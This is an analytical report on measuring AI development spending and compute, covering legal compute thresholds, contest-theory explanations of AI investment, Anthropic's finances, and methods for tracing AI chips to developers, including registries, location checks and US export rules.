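*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) points out another omission. DeepSeek improved V3 through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, in this case DeepSeek's own R1. The $5.6 million didn't include the cost of training R1, and DeepSeek hadn't published that cost at the time.

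CSET observes that developers usually leave out the earlier runs when they report on a final training run.

### Who decides what counts?

Without an accepted standard, each developer decides what to include in its figure for training compute. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI companies, published guidelines in 2024. According to Casper and colleagues, the guidelines recommend counting only the end-to-end training of a model and leaving out discarded branches and repeated computations. Casper and colleagues object that a developer could then stay below a legal threshold by moving much of its work into the exempt categories.

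They propose seven principles instead:

1. Count all the technical costs and compute that a developer uses in creating a model.
2. Leave out the cost of existing open resources that the developer obtained free from others.
3. Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society.
4. Accept reasonable estimates where exact records are impractical.
5. Require an itemised report that an auditor can check.
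6. Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute, either of which triggers the rules.
7. Update the thresholds and standards regularly.

Discarded runs count under the first principle. If a developer trains five versions of a model and releases the best, it has to count all five, because it had to compare them to find the best one. Compute for synthetic data and teacher models counts too. When a developer buys answers from another company's model, it may not know how much compute they took, but it can estimate this from the price.

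A model that someone else has published for free does not count. Its training history may be impossible to establish, and anyone can download it, so it gives the developer no special advantage. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing a half-finished model and then building on it without counting the compute already used. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released within, say, six months before the new project began.

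The sixth principle deals with a different way around the rules. A developer facing only a cost threshold could replace data written by people, which is expensive but takes no compute, with synthetic data, which is cheap but takes a lot of compute. A developer facing only a compute threshold could do the reverse.

These principles are meant to show which models deserve scrutiny, and they only partly suit measuring spending. Their definition of development excludes labour and hardware purchases. Leaving out open models suits both purposes, since the developer didn't pay for them. The exemption for safety work is less suitable for measuring spending, because a developer's total includes safety research whether or not it helps the company win.

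Research shared between models is harder to assign. Suppose a developer spends $900 million on experiments that help it build three models, and $50 million on each model's final run. One model costs $50 million if the experiments are excluded, $350 million if their cost is split equally, and $950 million if their full cost is counted for each model. With the last method, the three models add up to $2.85 billion, although the developer spent only $1.05 billion. Casper and colleagues accept that basic research will remain a grey area and rely on the itemised reports to show how developers treat it. Measuring the whole company's spending over a fixed period avoids the problem.

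### What legal thresholds count

Laws that use compute thresholds generally apply them to a single model. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. According to the act's introductory text, that total includes pre-training (the main phase, on a very large body of data), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning (further training for particular uses). California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes.

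The European text treats synthetic data as Casper and colleagues do, while the Californian definition doesn't mention it. Neither text explicitly includes discarded runs or the experiments that precede a final run. The Californian wording appears to count the original training of a model that a developer takes over from someone else. Casper and colleagues would exempt that training if the model was free and open.

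At 30 per cent utilisation and $2 per chip-hour, 10²⁵ FLOP cost about $19 million and 10²⁶ about $190 million. If only the final run counted towards the Californian threshold, a developer could spend $5 billion on experiments and $150 million on its largest final run without being covered by the law. A developer that spent $200 million on a single run and nothing on experiments would be covered, despite spending about one twenty-fifth as much in total.

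California's stricter duties apply only to companies whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. But revenue is a poor guide to spending. Anthropic had revenue of $386 million in 2024, below that threshold, and spent about $2.4 billion on compute.

OpenAI's spending has risen, but Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute in its final training run than GPT-4.5 had. New reinforcement-learning methods had made post-training, the later phase of training, much more productive. As an illustration, Epoch AI supposes that OpenAI spent $200 million on pre-training GPT-4.5 and $2 million on post-training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training could achieve similar performance.

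OpenAI needed many experiments to make those methods work, and its spending on research compute was on track to rise from $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once those experiments are included. Anyone who tracked only the final training runs of OpenAI's flagship models would have concluded that the company was cutting back.

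## Does the spending look like a winner-takes-all contest?

Developers' spending fits a contest for a few valuable positions better than one with a single winner. It also fits an industry that is growing to meet demand, and the published accounts are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

If the developers are in a contest, their spending should rise with the expected prize and respond to what rivals spend. Only a few firms should take part, laggards should drop out, and competition should use up much of the profit. These predictions can be compared with what the companies have done, though some are weaker tests than they seem.

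### The prize, the rivals and the laggards

Spending has risen along with the apparent prize. Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* cites a valuation of $965 billion for Anthropic in May 2026 and a press estimate of more than $2 trillion for its share sale. Anthropic's operating expenses nearly tripled between the first and third quarters of the year. But a higher valuation makes it easier to raise money, and fast-growing sales increase both valuation and spending, so valuation and spending would rise together even if Anthropic had no rivals.

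Tullock's contest doesn't predict matching increases in spending, though reporters often treat them as the clearest sign of a race. Suppose three equal firms compete for $90 billion and spend $20 billion each. If one raises its spending to $30 billion, either of the others would do best by cutting its spending to $17.1 billion, because an extra dollar now buys a smaller improvement in its chances. A firm in this contest raises its spending in response to a rival's increase only while its rivals' combined spending is below a quarter of the prize.

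Matching increases could also have other explanations. A firm may take a rival's spending as evidence that the prize is bigger than it thought. If all three firms in the example came to believe the prize was $120 billion, each would spend $26.7 billion. A better chip or a surge in customers would also raise every firm's spending at the same time.

*The AI Investment Cycle* (Goswami, 2026) describes a "strategic trap" in which investing heavily is the dominant choice for any large firm. In game theory, a dominant choice is the best one whatever rivals do. If heavy investment is dominant in that sense, firms would invest heavily without waiting to see what their rivals spent, so matching increases would not show that they were reacting to one another.

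Naudé and Dimitri argued that only the most competitive teams would take part, and the number of firms is about what they expected. Five American developers account for most of the spending at the frontier. But high fixed costs would also keep the number low, because a developer has to pay for research and a large training run before it has anything to sell.

Some laggards have dropped out. Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in March 2024, and Character.AI stopped training its own large models after Google hired its founders that August. Others, such as MiniMax, have stayed in with far less money. This doesn't fit an all-pay auction in which every firm values the prize differently, because only the two firms that value it most would spend anything. However, MiniMax may be competing for a different prize, such as the Chinese market.

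### The Bank for International Settlements model

*The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, is the most detailed attempt to apply contest theory to AI spending. It models firms that compete for a few dominant positions. Any firm's investment helps the whole industry advance, but most of the revenue goes to the winners. Each firm therefore invests partly to take revenue that a rival would otherwise have earned, which is a gain to the firm but not to the economy.

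Rungcharoenkitkul set the model's numbers to match data from company accounts and disclosed deals between AI companies. In the baseline, which he calls conservative, firms invest about 1.5 times the efficient level. When customers respond less to lower prices, firms invest around three times the efficient level.

An example shows why elasticity matters. Suppose three firms each sell 100 units of AI services for $100 billion, and one of them adds 10 units of capacity at a cost of $6 billion. If demand is so elastic that the price doesn't fall, the firm earns another $10 billion and its rivals lose nothing. If the price instead falls just enough to keep the industry's revenue at $300 billion, the firm's share rises from 100/300 to 110/310. It earns another $6.5 billion, so the investment is still worthwhile, but all of that revenue comes from its rivals, and the industry has spent $6 billion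 for no extra revenue.

Customers in the second case gain, because they get 310 units for the price of 300. How much investment is excessive depends on whether this gain counts. The BIS's annual report, *Progress and peril* (2026), uses the same model and defines the sector's net surplus as revenue minus capital expenditure and debt payments, which leaves out the customers' gain. If the efficient level of investment is based on the same definition, part of the estimated over-investment is a transfer to customers rather than waste.

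The two estimates imply very different amounts of excess spending. The annual report forecasts that the five largest cloud companies will spend over $1 trillion on AI-related capital expenditure in 2025 and 2026. If that sum were 1.5 times the efficient level, about $330 billion of it would be excessive. At three times the efficient level, the excess would be about $670 billion.

The model is dynamic, so the timing of investment matters too. Firms invest early to get a head start, before they know how productive the technology will be, and they borrow or sell stakes to one another to do it. The Business Times' *AI investment race could turn debt-fuelled boom to bust* quotes Rungcharoenkitkul as saying that more capacity raises "the productivity bar" the sector must clear. A larger boom is therefore more likely to disappoint, and does more damage when it does.

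If revenue is lower than expected, indebted firms have to sell equipment. AI chips have few uses outside the industry, so the likely buyers are other AI companies, which are short of money at the same time, and prices collapse. Losses grow with debt, and they can spread between firms because chip makers and cloud companies own stakes in the developers that buy from them. In the model, one firm's failure spreads further when these links run through fewer companies.

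The BIS annual report shows the sector's net surplus shrinking in two scenarios as total investment between 2025 and 2030 rises from $2 trillion to $4.5 trillion. In one scenario, AI earns the full expected revenue. In the other, productivity is half of what firms expected, some of the financing arrangements between them collapse, and the surplus can become negative.

The model assumes that AI companies are in a contest, so none of this shows that they are. Without competition for dominant positions, companies in the model would have no reason to over-invest. BIS writes only that the belief in a few eventual winners "may" partly drive the investment.

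### Borrowing to keep up

Executives have described the danger in terms similar to the theory's. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told investors in July 2024 that investing too little was far riskier than investing too much. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be unfortunate, but that moving too slowly was the higher risk.

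Statements like these come from people who are asking shareholders to accept the spending, and they don't necessarily imply a contest. Pichai also argued that any surplus equipment would remain useful to Google. Suppose an unneeded data centre would cost a company $3 billion, even after it found another use for the building and chips, while not having a data centre it needed would cost $5 billion in lost profit. If the company is as likely to need the data centre as not, it should build it even if it has no competitors.

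The companies' finances are stronger evidence because they show how far firms will go to keep spending. Operating cash flow is the cash a business brings in before it pays for lasting assets, and free cash flow is what remains afterwards. A company with $100 billion in operating cash flow that spends $95 billion on data centres has $5 billion left for dividends, acquisitions and debts. According to BIS, AI commitments at the five largest cloud companies are growing faster than their earnings and free cash flow, and some of the companies have issued debt to cover the difference. *Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes the same shift from cash flow to debt.

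Companies with such profitable older businesses would normally have little need to borrow, so the shift suggests that they think they would lose out by waiting. A rival might take a dominant position, or customers might want the capacity now and chips might be scarce later. BIS notes that shortages of electricity, advanced chips and grid equipment push companies into long contracts, which can cause over-investment even without a race for dominance.

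Some of the apparent demand also comes from companies financing their own customers. A cloud company that invests $10 billion in a developer may get that money back as payment for computing power, which raises its sales without any new money from outside customers. Goswami calls this a circular financing web. Because of it, developers' sales to their own customers are a better measure of final demand than sales of chips and cloud services.

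### Do profits rule out a contest?

Anthropic reported an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026, its first in the six quarters the prospectus covered. Its losses had shrunk quickly relative to sales, according to the annual and half-yearly figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and the later nine-month totals.

| Anthropic | Revenue ($ billion) | Operating profit or loss ($ billion) | Profit or loss per dollar of revenue |
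|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.04 | −0.55 | −$13.44 |
| 2024 | 0.39 | −2.98 | −$7.72 |
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.06 | −$1.76 |
| January to March 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 | −$0.35 |
| April to June 2026 | 11.56 | 0.97 | $0.08 |
| July to September 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | −$0.03 |

The loss for 2025 includes a $1.5 billion legal settlement. The third-quarter loss includes the $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations. Without that charge, Anthropic would have made a profit of about $1.4 billion that quarter.

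The theory doesn't predict that every developer will keep losing money, even if competition uses up the whole prize. Equal rivals in Tullock's contest each expect a profit, and in an all-pay auction the winner usually makes one while the losers lose everything they spent. One company's success therefore can't show whether the industry as a whole is covering its costs. In 2025, the latest year with figures for both companies, Anthropic and OpenAI together had operating losses of about $29 billion on revenue of $17.7 billion.

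The comparison also depends on the period measured. Anthropic lost a total of about $12.9 billion between the start of 2023 and September 2026, so even the $974 million profit recovers only a small part of its earlier losses. Some models also predict that firms will keep racing when they expect racing to leave them worse off, as Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found for markets above a critical size. Profits and losses are therefore both compatible with some version of the theory.

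Revenue per dollar of compute is harder to reconcile with a contest over a fixed prize. When firms compete for a fixed sum, each extra dollar of spending should bring in less revenue than the last. At Anthropic, revenue per dollar of compute rose from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, before slipping in the third. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times what it had been a year earlier, while its spending on compute was less than four times as high.

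The combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI rose from about $4.1 billion to $17.7 billion between 2024 and 2025, so Anthropic did not simply take this revenue from its main rival. Much of Anthropic's later growth came from customers it already had. Its prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which on the usual definition means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier.

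Anthropic had an ordinary reason to buy chips, because customers wanted more compute than it had. But it put most of its compute into research and internal use instead of serving more customers, so it evidently expected better models to be worth more than the sales it was turning away. That fits a contest, although a company without rivals might also give up sales today for a much better product next year.

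Competition also affects the supply of chips. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's cloud suppliers have been unwilling to provide all the capacity it wants and increasingly regard it as a competitor. If that is why they are holding back capacity, they are competing by limiting a rival's compute instead of outspending it, and a comparison of budgets would not show this.

It is too early to tell whether most of the large spending commitments will be profitable. Anthropic links its revenue per dollar of compute to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months in advance, so its profit in mid-2026 reflects decisions made around the start of 2025. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest contracts will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity is delivered. Anthropic earned $1.72 in revenue per dollar of compute in the third quarter of 2026. To maintain that ratio on the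 new contracts, it would need annual revenue of about $177 billion, compared with an annualized $68 billion in that quarter.

According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026), Anthropic can easily pay for its commitments if revenue keeps growing exponentially, but it could struggle if demand for products such as its coding assistant is close to saturation. The spending would look like good planning in the first case and a costly race in the second.

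### How long does a lead last?

In a winner-takes-all contest, the winner must stay ahead long enough to collect the prize. So far, technical leads have been short. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026) puts the half-life of a lead on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI models, at six to 12 months. *The Great AI Game*, from the Austrian international affairs institute oiip, reports that models anyone can download have repeatedly come close to the best private ones within months.

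Short leads make each victory less valuable, but they don't necessarily reduce spending. A new leader every few months could keep the firms that are behind spending, as in the contests Deng and colleagues studied, where a firm has to win several rounds in a row.

A developer's lasting advantage may come from its customers instead of its technology. PitchBook argues that the cost of switching suppliers lasts longer than a benchmark lead. A company that has built Claude into its software and trained its staff to use it may stay when a slightly better model appears. Open models can match Claude on a test without offering the same support. If customers do stay, several developers can each keep a profitable group of them, and a brief lead matters mainly when customers first choose a supplier.

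Contest theory can allow for several winners. *The AI investment race* cites a version of Tullock's contest by Clark and Riis (1996) in which the first winner takes one prize and the remaining firms compete for the next with the money they have already spent. If three equal firms compete for two prizes worth $50 billion each, they spend $41.7 billion in total, compared with $66.7 billion for a single prize of $100 billion. With two equal prizes, coming second is worth as much as coming first, so the firms have less to gain from outspending one another.

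The prize may be different for countries than for developers. The Austrian institute considers the competition between the United States and China a true race for first place, while other countries can manage with models that are good enough. A government that took this view might support a developer's spending even if the commercial prize didn't justify it.

### What prize would explain $60 billion of spending?

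One can also use the theory to infer the prize from spending. Suppose that three equal rivals spend $60 billion in all. In Tullock's contest, their total spending is two-thirds of the prize, so the prize must be $90 billion. In an all-pay auction, expected total spending equals the prize, so the prize must be about $60 billion.

| What the observer assumes | Total prize implied by $60 billion of spending |
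|---|---|
| Spending has only a weak effect on who wins (decisiveness of 0.5) | $180 billion |
| Tullock's contest with two equal winning positions | $144 billion |
| Tullock's contest with one winner | $90 billion |
| All-pay auction | $60 billion |
| Tullock's contest with one winner, if firms can recover half of what they spend | $45 billion |
| No contest | None |

The explanation in the last row doesn't involve rivalry. If each firm has its own customers, who will pay $22 billion for services that cost $20 billion to provide, the three firms will also spend a total of $60 billion. Economists call it an identification problem when several explanations predict the same observation, so we can't tell from the observation which is right.

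The firms may also have overestimated the prize, in which case their spending shows only what they believed it was worth. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) examines each part of the industry separately for signs of over-optimism. Chip makers may already be earning solid profits, while the valuations of model developers may depend on circular financing and optimistic assumptions about margins. The industry's total spending can therefore be part contest, part bubble and part sound investment.

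### Data that would separate the explanations

The firms' combined spending and profits add up to the prize, so spending of $60 billion and profits of $30 billion would indicate a prize of $90 billion. One could then use the prize to work out how decisive spending had been. But this would require profit figures for every firm, including the losers, over the whole race, so it could be done only after the race had ended.

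A setback to a single developer could provide an earlier test. Suppose a failed power connection delays a developer's new data centre by six months. If its rivals are only meeting demand, they should buy more capacity to serve the customers it can't, without changing their research plans. If they are racing, the delay should also change how much they spend on research. An observer would need monthly figures for each rival's research compute, separate from the compute that serves customers.

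Sales records could show how much a technical lead is worth. If a developer gains many customers whenever it releases the best model and loses them when a rival overtakes it, a small lead is decisive, but only while it lasts. If customers stay after a rival overtakes it, the early stages of the race matter most, because customers won then are kept. Researchers would need to know which customers switched, because a developer's total revenue can rise in a growing market even as its market share falls.

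In the BIS model, the elasticity of demand makes the difference between 1.5 and three times the efficient level, but it is hard to estimate from current sales. Anthropic said that its Opus 5.5 model, released in September 2026, cut the cost of a task by about 40 per cent compared with Opus 5, partly through a lower price. Comparing sales before and after the release wouldn't isolate the effect of price, because the new model was also better and a company that can't meet existing demand can sell more only when it gets more chips. A better test would be to offer the same model at different prices to similar customers, with enough capacity to serve them all.

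Developers' internal plans would be the most direct evidence. A board that approves a data centre will usually have seen a forecast of its revenue, and perhaps another that assumes a rival builds first. The company is in a contest if the project is worth building only because of what the rival might do, but ordinary demand is enough to explain a project that would be profitable whatever the rival does.

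## Can AI chips be traced to the developers who use them?

Outsiders can usually trace AI chips to the companies that buy them, but working out which developer uses them takes a lot of guesswork. For Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs, the high end of the best public estimate is more than two and a half times the low end.

### From the factory to the user

A company such as Nvidia designs a chip and pays a manufacturer, usually TSMC, to make it. Other companies package and test it. Each company knows how many chips it has handled, and designers normally give each chip a serial number, but the companies don't publish these records. Governments can demand some of these records. American export rules presume that certain advanced chips are controlled, and a November 2026 rule left manufacturers and packaging companies fewer ways to show otherwise when the designer isn't approved,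 according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Many chips then go to a server maker, which builds them into machines and sells them. Nvidia publishes its revenue, but it may record a sale when the server maker takes delivery, before the final buyer receives the machines. The server maker's invoices show where the machines were supposed to go, but chips can be diverted at this stage. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported that in March 2026 American prosecutors indicted a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro for allegedly diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

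The buyer may be a cloud company, a developer's parent company or a firm that leases chips to others. The buyer records every purchase but usually publishes only its total capital expenditure. If the chips need an export licence, the American government also knows the intended buyer, but a licence doesn't prove delivery. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes records that a congressional committee chairman released in November. The Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but none had shipped by May.

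A data centre's operator knows which chips it has installed and switched on. If it rents them out, it also knows who is paying for them, but its customer records are confidential. Developers seldom disclose which chips they use. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* (2026) examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform and found little information about the chips used to train them.

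Nvidia states in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of its revenue by buying cloud services from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI takes this company to be OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. Nvidia did not name the company or give the amount.

### Three public datasets

Epoch AI has tried to trace chips from sale to use through public evidence, with separate datasets for sales, owners and users. The sales dataset covers chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It estimates sales mainly from revenue, because designers often don't publish how many chips they sell. For example, a designer that earns $30 billion from a chip priced at $30,000 has sold about a million of them. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported the first total in January. By May, Epoch AI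 estimated that chips sold through the end of 2025 came to roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, its measure of a fleet's theoretical speed.

The second dataset, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, divides these chips among their owners. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Google and Oracle accounted for around half of Nvidia's revenue from its leading AI chips between 2023 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates each company's share from analysts' figures and capital expenditure. A significant minority of the world's AI compute is assigned to a group labelled "Other", so even the list of owners is incomplete.

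The third dataset, released in September 2026, estimates how much compute five American developers use, whoever owns the chips. Epoch AI doesn't yet cover Chinese developers. For each developer, Epoch AI sets a range for every uncertain quantity, repeatedly draws random values from those ranges, and calculates a total each time. The table shows the middle result and the range that contains 90 per cent of the results.

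| Developer, end of 2025 | Estimate (million H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Power capacity that OpenAI disclosed |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and an estimate of DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Power capacity given in an OpenAI memo |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and an estimate of the laboratory's share |
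| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Company statements about its data centres |

These figures come from the dataset's announcement. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher estimate for SpaceXAI, 0.64 million (range 0.59 to 0.79 million). It allows for a one-in-three chance that some of another 110,000 chips were already running by the end of the year.

The ranges depend on Epoch AI's judgement about how wrong each input could be. Other evidence makes the memo's figure for Anthropic plausible. Epoch AI estimates that the Amazon campus in Indiana that mainly serves Anthropic had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Anthropic was also renting chips elsewhere.

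The five estimates add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, less than a third of all the chips sold. But some of the chips sold were still in transit, in storage or awaiting installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million were operating if installation took three months, which would put the five developers' share at 38 per cent. If installation took six months, only 12 million were operating. The developers' share would then rise, but only to about 47 per cent, because Google and Meta would also have had fewer chips running. Epoch AI's conclusion that the five developers used less than half of the world's AI compute is therefore likely but not certain.

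The rest of the compute runs smaller developers' models, freely available models, and systems for tasks such as recommending videos or studying biology. Counting every AI chip would therefore greatly overstate how many the leading laboratories use to compete.

### Why the owner is often not the user

Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, more than any other company. Epoch AI assumes that about 3.4 million of them were operating. Google said that around half its AI compute went to its cloud business, which rents chips to companies such as Anthropic but also runs DeepMind's Gemini models for business customers. Epoch AI attributes 35 per cent of the cloud half and 57 per cent of the other half to DeepMind:

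3.4 million × (0.5 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.57) ≈ 1.6 million.

The 57 per cent is mostly informed guesswork, because Google doesn't publish how much compute its advertising, search and translation services use. Epoch AI considers anything from 40 to 80 per cent plausible, and that uncertainty alone means DeepMind's total could be anywhere from about 1.3 million to 2 million.

Recommender systems, which choose the posts and advertisements users see, create a similar problem at Meta. Epoch AI assumes that about half of Meta's working chips went to its AI laboratory. Some of the evidence for this is thin, including offhand remarks by analysts on a podcast that recommender systems used 50 to 60 per cent of the chips. Meta said in early 2025 that most of that year's capital expenditure would go to its core business, but this included spending unrelated to AI.

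The developer using the chips can also change while the chips stay where they are. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre near Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX still owned the chips, so a list of owners would not have shown that SpaceXAI had lost the use of them to a competitor. SpaceX also agreed to rent 110,000 chips to Google from October.

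### Power and satellite images

A data centre's power capacity limits how many chips it can run, but estimating its computing power from that capacity requires knowing which chips it uses. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server, networking and other computing equipment. Nvidia's newer GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but has 2.53 times the rated speed. One gigawatt can therefore run about 690,000 H100s, or enough GB200s to match the rated speed of about 1.2 million H100s.

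Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling shortly before. It is also unsure whether OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts covers only the computing equipment or also cooling and other losses, but thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it covers only the equipment. If the figure covers both, OpenAI had just over 1 million H100-equivalents instead of 1.74 million.

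Satellite images can help show when data centres were built. SpaceX disclosed that it had 1 gigawatt of capacity at the end of March 2026, but gave no figure for December 2025. Epoch AI's analysis of satellite images suggested that SpaceX's Colossus 2 site still had only its first 110,000 chips in January 2026. Satellite images are most useful when a developer's chips are concentrated in a few places. At the end of 2025, the two Colossus sites held about 90 per cent of SpaceXAI's estimated compute, and the Indiana campus held about 40 per cent of Anthropic's. OpenAI's chips were more scattered.

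An image can't identify the tenant, however. For example, Amazon has a data centre in Mississippi with about 200,000 H100-equivalents. At least one analyst thinks Anthropic uses it, but Epoch AI is less sure that Anthropic is the only user. Images and power capacity also don't show how busy the chips are, or whether they are training a model or serving customers.

### How should different chips be compared?

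Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100-equivalents. This measure compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, or on 16-bit numbers for chips that can't handle 8-bit ones. It doesn't account for utilisation, which depends heavily on the software and the connections between chips.

The comparison is least reliable when memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read data from its memory, limits the chip more than arithmetic speed does. Nvidia's H20, designed for China under American export limits, is much slower at arithmetic than the H100 but has slightly more memory bandwidth.

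Suppose each chip runs a model with 70 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. Stored as 8-bit numbers, they take up 70 gigabytes. To produce each token (a word or part of a word) for a single user, the chip must read all 70 gigabytes but perform only about 140 billion operations. An H100 takes 0.02 seconds to read the parameters and less than 0.0001 seconds to do the arithmetic, so its arithmetic units are idle almost all the time. When the chip processes many tokens together, as in training, it can use each parameter many times after reading it once, and arithmetic then limits its speed.

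| | H100 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical speed, trillion 8-bit operations a second | 1,979 | 296 |
| H100-equivalents | 1 | 0.15 |
| Memory bandwidth, terabytes a second | 3.35 | 4.0 |
| Tokens a second for one user, limited by memory | 48 | 57 |
| Tokens a second in very large batches, limited by arithmetic | about 14,100 | about 2,100 |

The H20 counts as less than a sixth of an H100, but it would serve a single user faster. Developers normally process requests from many users together, so the difference in practice lies somewhere between the last two rows. A tracker can put more weight on arithmetic when comparing capacity for training, but it also needs to know the memory bandwidth when comparing capacity for serving users. Even that isn't enough for designs such as Groq's, which keep data in fast memory on the chip and have no separate high-bandwidth memory to measure.

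The same number of H100-equivalents can also cost developers different amounts. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that an hour on a TPUv7 costs 44 per cent less than an hour on a GB200, counting purchase and running costs. Google also doesn't pay a cloud company's profit on its own chips, so Epoch AI infers that DeepMind's compute costs less than $1 per H100-equivalent per hour. At $1 an hour, a million H100-equivalents would cost $8.8 billion a year. A developer renting them at $2 an hour would pay $17.5 billion.

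### A registry of chips

A chip registry could replace many of these estimates with records. The manufacturer would enter each new chip, the buyer and seller would both confirm every sale, and the owner would report chips that it moved, scrapped or lost. A secret cryptographic key built into each chip is harder to forge than a serial number, which is easy to copy onto another chip or a false document. This is because the chip can sign a message with the key without revealing the key.

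Owners would need a reason to keep the registry up to date, and a refundable deposit could provide one. The manufacturer might pay $2,000 on a $40,000 chip, and whoever owned the chip would receive $400 a year for five years after proving they still had it. If nobody claimed the money, inspectors would know which chips to look for and who had them last.

To show what developers use, the registry would have to include rentals, since OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Recording rentals would take much more work than recording sales, because some customers rent by the hour and a cloud company may move their work from one chip to another. Malaysia has announced a more limited measure. Its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US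 AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Checking where chips are

The United States has concentrated on finding out whether exported chips end up in China. One way to check a chip's location is to time a signal, which can't travel faster than light. A computer in a known place sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and returns it. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel in both directions. Network delays can only make the chip seem farther away than it is.

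CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country a chip is in, but not enough to reliably identify the building. It may also not be enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru, which is less than 20 miles away.

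Nvidia already offers a tool called Fleet Intelligence, which runs on customers' servers and sends data about the chips to Nvidia. It can confirm cryptographically that newer chips are genuine, but it can't do this for H100s and others of their generation (TecnoAndroid, *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri*, 2026). On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). Nvidia gave no starting date, and TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that it hasn't disclosed any penalties.

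The tool covers more than 100,000 chips. Even if all were as fast as GB200s, they would equal about 250,000 H100s, or 2 per cent of the 13 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

### American legislation and export rules

The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking or a way of monitoring inventories for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reports that on 3 December the last congressional leader whose consent it needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill. Congress had not passed that bill by 4 December, so the act was not yet law.

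The Semiconductor Industry Association has called the required tracking mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion article against the measure. Nvidia's tool weakens the claim that tracking is infeasible, but nobody has published a test of how well it works when an owner tries to hide chips.

A separate export rule came into force on 19 November 2026. Suppliers need a licence to send chips to a data centre if they know it will provide more than a set amount of compute to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres must be able to show who their customers are. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, if the data centre starts serving such a company. WilmerHale's *US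 Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) questions whether existing law gives the Commerce Department this power, because the department had advised that selling computing services didn't count as an export.

The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which multiplies a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second by the length in bits of the numbers it uses. An H100 scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Multiplying by length keeps a chip from scoring higher merely because it uses shorter numbers. But the measure ignores memory, so about 5,070 H20s would have the same score as 760 H100s despite having eight times as much memory bandwidth.

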